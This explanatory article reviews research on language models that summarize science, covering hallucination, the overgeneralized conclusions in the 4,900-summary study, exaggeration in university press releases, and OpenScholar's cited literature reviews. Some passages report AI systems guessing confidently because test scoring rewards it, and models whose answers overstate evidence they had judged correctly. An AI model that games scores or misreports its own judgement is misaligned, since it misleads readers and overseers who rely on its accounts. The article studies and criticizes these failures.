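# Human oversight of AI-written science summaries and responsibility for their errors

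## How science summaries are made, how they go wrong, and what responsibility means

A science summary is a short text that tells readers what a study found, so that they need not read the study itself. Abstracts, press releases and news stories are examples, and people used to write nearly all of them. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, now write them too, for journalists, researchers, patients and anyone who types a question into a search engine. An automated summary is one that a language model wrote, whether or not a person reads it before release, and often nobody does. Human oversight means that a person has the power to examine the text, correct it or hold it back, and has the time and knowledge to do so.

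### From the study to the reader

Researchers usually include a discussion in their paper, where they weigh the result and admit its limits, and an abstract, where they summarize the paper in a paragraph. Reviewers and editors read the paper before a journal publishes it. If the result looks newsworthy, a university press officer drafts a release with the scientists, and a journalist turns the release into a story, which is the only account many readers see. Almost every step shortens the text, and qualifications are the easiest words to cut. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) compared papers, press releases and news stories in one field and found far less speculation in the papers than in the releases or stories.

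People now use language models at several of these steps. Some authors draft abstracts with them, and this may be making the writing less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning papers from before and after the models spread, and finds that hedging words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, a drop of 22.8%. The timing suggests that the models contributed but doesn't prove it, and the figure covers only one field. On the readers' side, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information.

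A model that answers a question about a paper may have seen only the abstract, because the full text is behind a paywall. To test whether this matters, Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, read full articles from eight journals and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the main result was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion; in the humanities and social science journals, they were about equally strong in all three sections. So a summary can match an abstract exactly and still state the result more strongly than the full paper does. The ratings come from one model and the journals from one publisher.

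### Why fluent text departs from its source

A model writes a summary the same way it writes any other text. Given the paper and the instruction, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The paper makes words that match its content much more probable. But the model has also learned general patterns of what papers on a subject tend to include, and a sentence that fits those patterns can be probable even when this paper contains nothing like it. The basic procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the source. Researchers call a result with no basis in the source or in fact a hallucination.

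Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain these errors statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, and they prove that a model's rate of false output after its first stage of training is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no judgement. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for that response, so a model can expect a higher score if it guesses.

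The birthday argument fits a model working from memory better than one with the paper in front of it, although the mathematics covers both. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for errors: a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, and human raters' habit of rewarding answers that agree with them. It also notes contrary evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Some errors are therefore to be expected, but none of this shows how many.

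### The kinds of error

In *GenAI summaries of articles*, Bednar (2025) catalogued 39 errors that ChatGPT made when summarising seven articles and five books. The first two examples below are his, and the others are simple illustrations.

- Invented content: ChatGPT credited a 2017 review of hospital cybersecurity with a description of phishing. The review does not mention phishing.
- Wrong numbers: ChatGPT cited page 140 of a book that has 108 pages.
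- Lost qualifiers: "the drug may help some patients over 60" becomes "the drug helps patients". The new claim reaches further than the old one, which makes it an overgeneralization.
- Correlation told as cause: people who sleep badly have more headaches, and the summary blames the headaches on bad sleep. The headaches might be spoiling the sleep, or stress might be producing both.
- Omission: a summary for patients gives a treatment's benefit and leaves out its main side effect.

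Bednar pasted the text of each article into ChatGPT, typically asked for 200 words on its main arguments about cybersecurity, and then looked in the source for support for each factual statement. He went back to the source more than three times for every deviation he recorded. He found 39 errors, 26 in the summaries of articles and 13 in the summaries of books. He sorted them under five labels (factual incorrectness, misinterpretation, missed information, partial incorrectness and fabrication), and an error could have more than one. In his tables, 33 of the 39 errors are labelled as fabrication and only two as missed information. His method probably explains much of this imbalance, because someone who checks the statements in a summary will find fabrications but can easily overlook what the summary left out.

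The catalogue also consists of chosen examples and gives no error rate. Bednar was the only reader, and he does not state which version of ChatGPT he used. He never supplied three of the five books, so ChatGPT described those without their text. He acknowledges that much of the content was reasonable but reports significant errors in every summary he examined.

It helps to judge a summary's factual accuracy separately from its faithfulness, which is its agreement with its source, whether or not the source is right. In one entry, ChatGPT dated the WannaCry attack on Britain's health service to May 2017 and cited a 2020 article. Bednar marked this as an error because the article refers to an attack in 2016. WannaCry did strike in May 2017, so the date is accurate but unfaithful to the source.

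The problem persists in newer models. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with prompts that forbade any information from outside the trial record. An annotator graded 51 of the outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six dimensions. Avoidance of unsupported claims averaged 1.55, the lowest score by a clear margin, and accuracy of numbers averaged 2.29. This is weak evidence because it rests on one annotator and 51 outputs. The problem looks milder in a much larger study that Williams cites, in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label 12,999 sentences of clinical summaries. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations were serious. Even at that rate, about one in seven ten-sentence summaries would contain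 at least one hallucination, if errors occur independently.

People also write statements that their source doesn't support, sometimes on purpose. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. Crowd raters scored the human texts higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but scored GPT and Claude higher on coherence. This is worrying because someone who judges a text by how well it reads may prefer the less faithful one. When the researchers checked claims in science news against the source paper alone, however, the human texts scored below the models' average. Their scores recovered once the check included outside knowledge. Human writers had more often added true background to help the reader, which a strict comparison with the source counts as error.

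### How people did before the machines

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) is the best-known measurement of how people distort science when they summarize it. The researchers collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and matched each with its paper and any news coverage, 668 stories in all. Coders graded the claims on ordered scales. The scale for correlational research had seven steps, including, in ascending order, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "might increase cancer risk" and, at the top, "increases cancer risk". A release counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's.

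Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on 348 press releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015, this time with two coders on every item. They reported the results in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News stories, 2011: release exaggerated / not | News stories, 2014–15: release exaggerated / not |
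|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause claimed from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animal or cell result applied to humans | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

Each of the 2011 percentages for releases covers only part of the 462. The 40% is a share of the 213 sets of documents in which advice appeared somewhere, the 33% is a share of the 182 releases on correlational research, and the 36% is a share of the 105 releases on animals, cells or simulations.

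The finding about causal claims was replicated almost unchanged, but the finding about advice was not. Bratton and colleagues suspect the measure is at fault, because a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate counts as exaggerating if the paper contained no such warning. They attribute the fall in animal-to-human claims to a 2014 agreement in which many UK institutions promised to mention animal research openly. Neither study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, though a Dutch replication did. The two studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

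The measured rate of exaggeration depends on how finely claims are graded. Readers do not reliably treat "might", "linked to" and "associated with" as different strengths, and a coarser scale that merges them cuts the 2011 rate for causal claims from 33% to 19%. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, used such a scale and found that the rate fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the BMJ study came out. They acknowledge that the drop may be chance. About 40% of the 168 observational papers in their sample already made causal claims, so even a faithful summary of one of those papers would repeat the overstatement.

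Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, analysed more than 90,000 abstracts and found causal wording more common among less experienced authors and smaller teams, so the wording depends on more than the evidence. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, found that 39 of 61 press releases about a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head used stronger causal language than the paper's abstract. Their scoring is crude because it averages points for individual words regardless of context ("effect" always earns two), and the reviewers knew whose work they were scoring.

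### Checking a summary and answering for it

Most of those press releases went through review before release, because universities generally do not issue one until the scientists have approved it. The exaggerations still got past the people who knew the studies best. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason, because in a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists were willing to call their own releases exaggerated. Reviewers can also miss errors through inattention. *Averaging Bias* (2026) re-examined 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged in summaries that human annotators had passed as faithful. A closer reading confirmed that 61 of them were unfaithful.

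Correction after complaint, in which the text is published and someone fixes it if a reader objects, is a weaker safeguard. It requires a reader who has the source to hand, notices the error and has somewhere to report it. The text must also still be in one place, where a correction will reach the people it misled. With no review at all, nobody is assigned to check the model's text before or after it reaches readers. Shao's example is Google's AI Overview, a generated answer that appears with search results, which in February 2025 presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

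Responsibility for such errors has several senses, and one can apply without the others. The duty to check is a duty to compare the text with its source before release. Answerability is the duty to explain an error and correct it, and it can exist without any legal penalty. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, stop or correct, which a court or regulator can enforce. A scientist who approves a press release has a duty to check it, and the university that issued it ought to answer for it, but the matter will rarely reach a court. By contrast, Air Canada was held liable in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, although no employee had approved the reply. Shao points out that hallucinated content often has no identifiable author, which may make readers less likely to challenge it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who should answer for errors in that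 situation.

Any particular case raises the questions of what the summary got right or wrong, who checked it, who could correct it, and who answered for it. The first three are fairly easy to answer for the 2011 press releases. A third or more of the relevant releases went beyond their papers, the scientists had approved them, and the universities could have corrected them. On the fourth, Sumner and colleagues hold the scientific authors mostly responsible and say journalists still have a duty to cross-check, but they mainly blame competition and self-promotion among universities and the pressure on journalists' time. That may well be a fair account of the causes, but it doesn't identify anyone a misled reader could contact.

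## An experiment on 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee tried to measure how often a language model's summary goes further than its source, and whether a careful person summarizing the same text would do better. The comparison matters because people exaggerate findings too. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models and coded whether the conclusions were broader than those in the source. Nobody edited the summaries before the coding, so the results describe text that no one has reviewed.

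Most of the models broadened conclusions, and three of them did so for more than half of the medical abstracts under at least one prompt. The finding that models tend to broaden conclusions is fairly secure for medical research, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the study counts as a broad conclusion. Much of the coverage exaggerated the effect.

### How the test worked

The researchers began in January 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. Some models also summarized 100 full clinical articles. Each of these articles already had a human summary in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts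 write up new studies for other experts. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

The researchers used three main prompts, though not with every model. The simple prompt asked for a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. They collected 400 summaries at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable word. Most of the others came from temperature 0.7 or from the ordinary chat websites, where users can't change the setting.

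Coders then looked for three features in the conclusions of each source and each summary.

- Generics, which describe a whole category with no quantity attached. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide beat placebo on blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
- Present tense. An abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
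- Advice to act. The authors of one abstract said their results supported the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

A text with at least one of these features counted as having a generalized conclusion, called a broad conclusion below. Any other text counted as restricted. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can evidently apply these categories consistently, but that doesn't show that everything in them is an error.

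### Counting the broad conclusions

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them with the simple prompt, 65 of its summaries had one.

ChatGPT-4o turned a restricted conclusion into a broad one 48 times and did the reverse three times, so the number of broad conclusions rose by a net 45, from 20 to 65. Only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions to begin with. The model broadened 60% of these, which is the relevant figure for someone reading a summary of a carefully worded medical abstract.

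The net count is more misleading for other models. Across all 200 abstracts, LLaMA 2 broadened 43 conclusions and narrowed 17, a net rise of 26. Claude 2 broadened ten and narrowed 13, so its total fell only slightly, from 108 to 105. That small change makes its summaries look almost perfectly faithful, but the 13 narrowed conclusions don't help a reader who saw one of the ten broadened ones.

The table gives the number of summaries with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. A perfectly faithful model would score 20.

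| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
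| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. The exception was ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI offered only as a research preview at the time. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but did not test, that training models to be helpful made the newer ones worse, because the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident and widely applicable answers.

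### Why "five times more likely" is wrong

The researchers compared the 600 article summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by human experts in Journal Watch. The Journal Watch summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they had broad conclusions, but the models' summaries did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the Journal Watch summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

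Odds are different from probability. If 20 of 100 abstracts have a broad conclusion, the probability is 20%, but the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For ChatGPT-4o's 65 summaries the probability is 65% and the odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86. So the probability rose by a factor of 3.25 while the odds rose by a factor of 7.4. (The paper's own figure for this model is about 9, because it comes from a regression that takes other conditions into account.)

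An odds ratio and a ratio of probabilities are nearly equal when an event is rare and differ more as it becomes common. If a tenth of the Journal Watch summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries had them, or 3.5 times the share. If half of the Journal Watch summaries had them, the models' share would be 83%, or 1.7 times as high. The ratio of probabilities must be below 4.85 whatever the Journal Watch share is. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to have broad conclusions. That figure can't be a ratio of probabilities, because it would require 780 of every 100 summaries to have broad conclusions.

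The misreading starts in the paper's abstract, which puts "nearly five times more likely" directly before the odds ratio. The news release, Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, repeated the phrase without the odds ratio. It also appears in a scholarly guide for life scientists, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the figure to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries", but the comparison with experts covered 600 summaries and included no Llama model. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* says models "like ChatGPT and DeepSeek" reach inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, but the 73% is LLaMA 3.3's net rise under the accuracy prompt. Earlier researchers measured much the same loss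 of qualifiers in press releases.

The 4.85 is also an average over models whose results varied widely. Converting the regression coefficients gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo (when used through its API), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo's p-value of 0.017 is above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers set for these comparisons, so the evidence that models do worse than experts comes mainly from the other models.

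Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that Journal Watch is a demanding comparison. Its writers are specialists with little reason to hype a study, and press officers might have done no better than the models.

### Temperature, prompts and the choice of model

At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The paper's wording is "76% less likely", which again refers to odds, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 19%. This is a large effect, and changing the temperature adds no expense. Publishers and developers can change it if they run a model through its programming interface, but people using an ordinary chat website can't.

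The accuracy prompt backfired, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 relative to the simple prompt. For DeepSeek, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to being told not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Length might also explain some of the increase. A single broad claim was enough to classify a summary as broad, so a prompt that produced longer summaries would tend to raise the count, and the regression did not control for length. Whatever the cause, editors shouldn't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt helps.

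Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did better with the accuracy prompt, and the Claude models broadened conclusions least overall, so the researchers recommend Claude for summarizing science. But they go too far when they say the tendency was absent in Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 40 broad conclusions and ChatGPT-4.5 had 41, compared with 20 in the abstracts. The researchers call only ChatGPT-4.5 significantly different from the abstracts, because its p-value was 0.047 and Claude's was 0.064, but neither meets their corrected threshold of 0.025. The two models did about equally well in a small test, and both probably broadened conclusions.

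### Is the present tense an error?

One of the paper's examples of an overgeneralization is a DeepSeek summary of a weight-loss surgery study. The abstract said the surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed "was" to "is". Scientists often report findings in the present tense, and most readers would not call that a distortion. The summary kept the population, the comparison with no surgery and both outcomes, and many editors would accept it.

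Tense seems to have decided the whole classification. For the older models, the paper breaks the changes down by type for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries counted as broadened equals the number that moved from past to present tense, and the number counted as narrowed equals the number that moved the other way. This is unsurprising, since a generic is in the present tense by definition and advice nearly always is. The paper gives no such breakdown for the newer models, but the coders applied the same definitions to them.

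The study measured more than grammar, since changes of tense often came with the loss of a quantity or a limit, as in the dulaglutide example. The classification also misses some broadening, because an abstract with one present-tense conclusion already counts as broad, so its summary cannot count as broader. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries, but only 41 counted as broadened. The totals therefore mix harmless changes with serious ones and leave out some that may be serious.

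Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how readers interpret these wordings. They took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They showed the sentences to 432 people (192 laypeople and 240 with graduate or professional degrees). Each person rated how widely a finding applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same sentences in 50 runs each.

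Across all groups, putting a finding in the past tense instead of the generic lowered readers' ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points. The effect is modest, and Peters and colleagues cite an earlier study of laypeople that found no such difference. Readers also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, which should reassure writers who worry that the past tense sounds weak.

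The differences between groups are more troubling. Laypeople thought the generics applied more widely than scientists did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may mean something narrower than the public understands. Both models rated the generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. They also rated them as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point. The researchers who ran the experiment had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

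They also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often because the wording was confident and direct. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", so not all models share this preference. A model's survey answers are weak evidence about how it will write a summary, and 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 people. Still, ChatGPT-5's preference fits with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that earlier models tended to replace limited claims with generics.

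Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction telling the model to summarize results in the past tense. This proposal now looks weaker. The score follows tense so closely that the instruction would improve it almost automatically, but it would not restore a missing dose or age group. Some survey participants also thought that "was an effective treatment" might mean that the treatment had stopped working.

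### Faithful to what?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against its source and did not check whether the source's own conclusion was justified. This is reasonable for a study of faithfulness, since a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked for a better-supported claim. But it means that some of the broadened conclusions may have been true, and that a model could get a perfect score by repeating an abstract's exaggeration.

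That second possibility is a real concern. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalize from their samples automatically and often without sufficient evidence. Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* reports that hedging fell in machine-learning papers while assertive wording stayed about level, so the papers seem to have become less cautious without explicitly claiming certainty more often.

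The mix of journals also limits what the experiment can show. Broad conclusions already appeared in 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals, compared with 20 of the 100 medical ones, so a model could broaden only 12 of the multidisciplinary abstracts. With the simple prompt, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 broad summaries of that group, which was hardly any net change. Nearly all of the net rise came from medicine, where leading journals commonly prefer the past tense, and the researchers tested the six newer models only on medical texts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how faithfully models summarize physics or psychology. The researchers defend the emphasis on medicine because an overbroad claim there can lead a doctor to an unsafe treatment, but they say other fields may differ.

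Most of the summaries in the experiment were generated from abstracts alone. Abstracts often state a result more strongly than the discussion section does, so this could add exaggeration that the coding would not detect. Thelwall calls the likely consequence a weak hallucination, in which the summary contains no false facts but misrepresents the strength of the evidence. He inferred this from a model's ratings of sections of papers and did not test any summaries. He argues that a model should do the rating because a model will be reading the abstract and passing the result on to users. That is a fair reason to use a model to test how models read abstracts, but a model that rates an abstract as confident might still write a cautious summary of it.

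In the experiment, summaries by models that read full articles still contained broad conclusions far more often than the articles did, with an odds ratio of 6.72. A model may need the full text to write a properly qualified summary, but having it was not enough for these models.

Staying close to the source's vocabulary doesn't help much either, because a summary can reuse most of an abstract's words and still drop a qualifier such as "among patients over 60". Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, gave five freely downloadable models 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, and asked for very short summaries, typically one sentence long. They compared the 178,105 results with short summaries that researchers had written for annotated bibliographies. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models.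 Lyu and Ke did not measure whether the summaries' claims were accurate or too broad.

Lyu and Ke's results weaken one defence of broad wording, that it makes science easier to read. The models' summaries were harder to read than the abstracts they were supposed to simplify. On a standard formula that estimates the years of schooling a text requires, the researchers' summaries scored 15.3, the abstracts 16.2 and the models' summaries between 18.1 and 23.8. Lengths also varied widely. One model, Qwen3, averaged 153 words, while the researchers averaged 25. Lyu and Ke conclude that people need to check such summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers may have read the full papers and the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

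### Models since replaced

All ten models in the experiment are now old, though the study came out quickly, on 30 April 2025, within two months of the last tests. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 evaluations of AI models published in the year to July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each evaluation was 281 days at publication, and 395 days for journal articles. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a public successor. Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the 40 himself, with AI assistance, and was the only coder, so the figures aren't rates for the whole field.

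A much larger audit found a similar pattern. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They then scored those models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated when they ran their tests, the gap was only 3.52 points, so estimated dates may explain part of the larger figure. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. "AI chatbots exaggerate science" is the same kind of generic claim, usually based on models from 2025 or earlier.

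Iacono suggests that rankings and capability scores go out of date fastest, that patterns of error may last longer, and that findings about people often last longest. On that view, the advice to choose Claude is probably out of date, the models' tendency to broaden claims needs retesting, and the results on how laypeople read generics should hold up for some time.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released that year. The closest evidence concerns longer reports, which AI systems write after searching the web for sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted the main conclusions from such reports and had a model compare each one with the documents the report cited. The model scored each conclusion from 1 (well supported) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), with 3 or more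 meaning that the claim was materially too strong. On one set of research questions, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 51% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the task and the scoring are different. The scoring is also rough. In a check on 73 claims, one of the human annotators agreed with only 62% of the judgements that a claim was materially too strong. Still, the results suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2025, and they don't support a general preference for Claude.

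Instructions worked better when Singha Roy and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to match the strength of its claims to the evidence and also gave it the full text of the documents it had cited. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol. Neither the instructions nor the documents alone helped nearly as much. In the original reports, Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they probably missed many qualifications.

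Some newer models can identify an overstatement and still make it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had already studied them. Asked for a direct judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. Its ordinary answers plainly said so only 8% of the time, and they overstated how much related papers had settled. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their reports. When Zyskind instead built the answers from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of each cited paper, Astra's rate of plain reporting rose to 95%. Under the 2025 accuracy prompt, by contrast, models had to write the summary and take care over its accuracy in a single step.

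## OpenScholar and the literature summaries that experts preferred

The best evidence for trusting automated summaries comes from systems that search for relevant papers before they write, and then cite them. A leading example is OpenScholar, which researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, presented in *Nature* in February 2026. It answers a scientist's question with a short review of what several papers found. In a test with expert judges, its answers did about as well as those of human experts, and a version with a larger model did better.

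The experts' preference is good evidence that such reviews are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because an expert can prefer an answer without checking its claims. A study of cancer papers from August 2026 tested faithfulness more directly, and the two strongest models did very well. But even a perfectly faithful summary misleads if the journal has withdrawn the paper, and literature-search tools often don't show the withdrawal.

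### How OpenScholar writes an answer

A model without a search tool can produce a reference that looks real but matches no paper. OpenScholar uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant text and the model then writes using it. Akari Asai, the lead author, described the system in Ai2's *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*.

1. The developers split 45 million open-access papers into roughly 240 million passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers.
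2. A second model scores those passages for relevance and keeps the best ones.
3. The language model reads the question and the chosen passages, and drafts an answer with citations.
4. The model writes comments on its own draft. If the question is how to cool tiny levitated particles, for instance, it might note that the draft covers only one method.
5. The system searches for more papers to fill the gap, and the model revises the draft. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, explains that this cycle continues until the answer meets set thresholds for factuality and citation accuracy.
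6. The system checks the citations and gives the user the final answer.

This procedure compares the draft with sources, which ordinary text generation does not do. It also draws on the full text of papers, as Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains, so it can find a caveat that the abstract leaves out. But a model makes the comparison, and the same model writes and criticizes the draft, so it may well miss its own mistakes. No person reads the answer before the user does.

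### What the judges preferred

The researchers tested the procedure with their own small language model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, 16 experts compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with human answers. Scientists who had, or were working towards, a PhD wrote the human answers, spending about an hour on each.

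University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that the judges preferred the small model's answers to the human ones 51% of the time, the GPT-4o version's answers 70% of the time, and the answers of GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time. The 51% is rough parity. Its margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way if there was one comparison per question. According to Ai2's earlier account of the test, the judges could also declare a tie, so the human answers didn't necessarily win the other 49%.

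The result for invented citations is clearer, because whether a paper exists is a matter of fact. GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78% to 90% of its citations. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) adds that when models without retrieval cited real papers, most of the papers' abstracts did not support the claims. The researchers found no invented citations in OpenScholar's answers on computer science or biomedicine.

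GPT-4o is an old model, however. Turner's impression is that the best models of spring 2026 invented far fewer references, though he offers no measurements. Many commercial chatbots also now search before they answer. Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, quotes a *Nature* news report that "deep research" tools built on similar methods have greatly improved commercial models' accuracy. So the test provides strong evidence for retrieval but little evidence about whether OpenScholar is still better than its rivals.

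### Longer answers and better ones

The OpenScholar answers were much longer than the human ones. The two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education. The researchers attribute the judges' preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. A longer answer has more room for both, so the judges may have been rewarding length as much as skill. An expert with an hour to write might have covered more if asked for a longer answer.

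Length probably doesn't fully explain the experts' preferences. Times Higher Education doesn't specify which version wrote the longer answers, but if it lists the word counts in the same order as the preference rates, experts preferred the 1,447-word answers 51% of the time and the 706-word answers 70% of the time. Comparing answers of equal length would help settle this, but neither Ai2's post nor the university's release reports such a comparison.

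A more serious problem is that judges can prefer answers that aren't faithful to the literature. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to an expert's in nearly a third of cases, even though most of the papers it cites don't exist. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, therefore treats expert preference and citation correctness in the OpenScholar study as separate measures.

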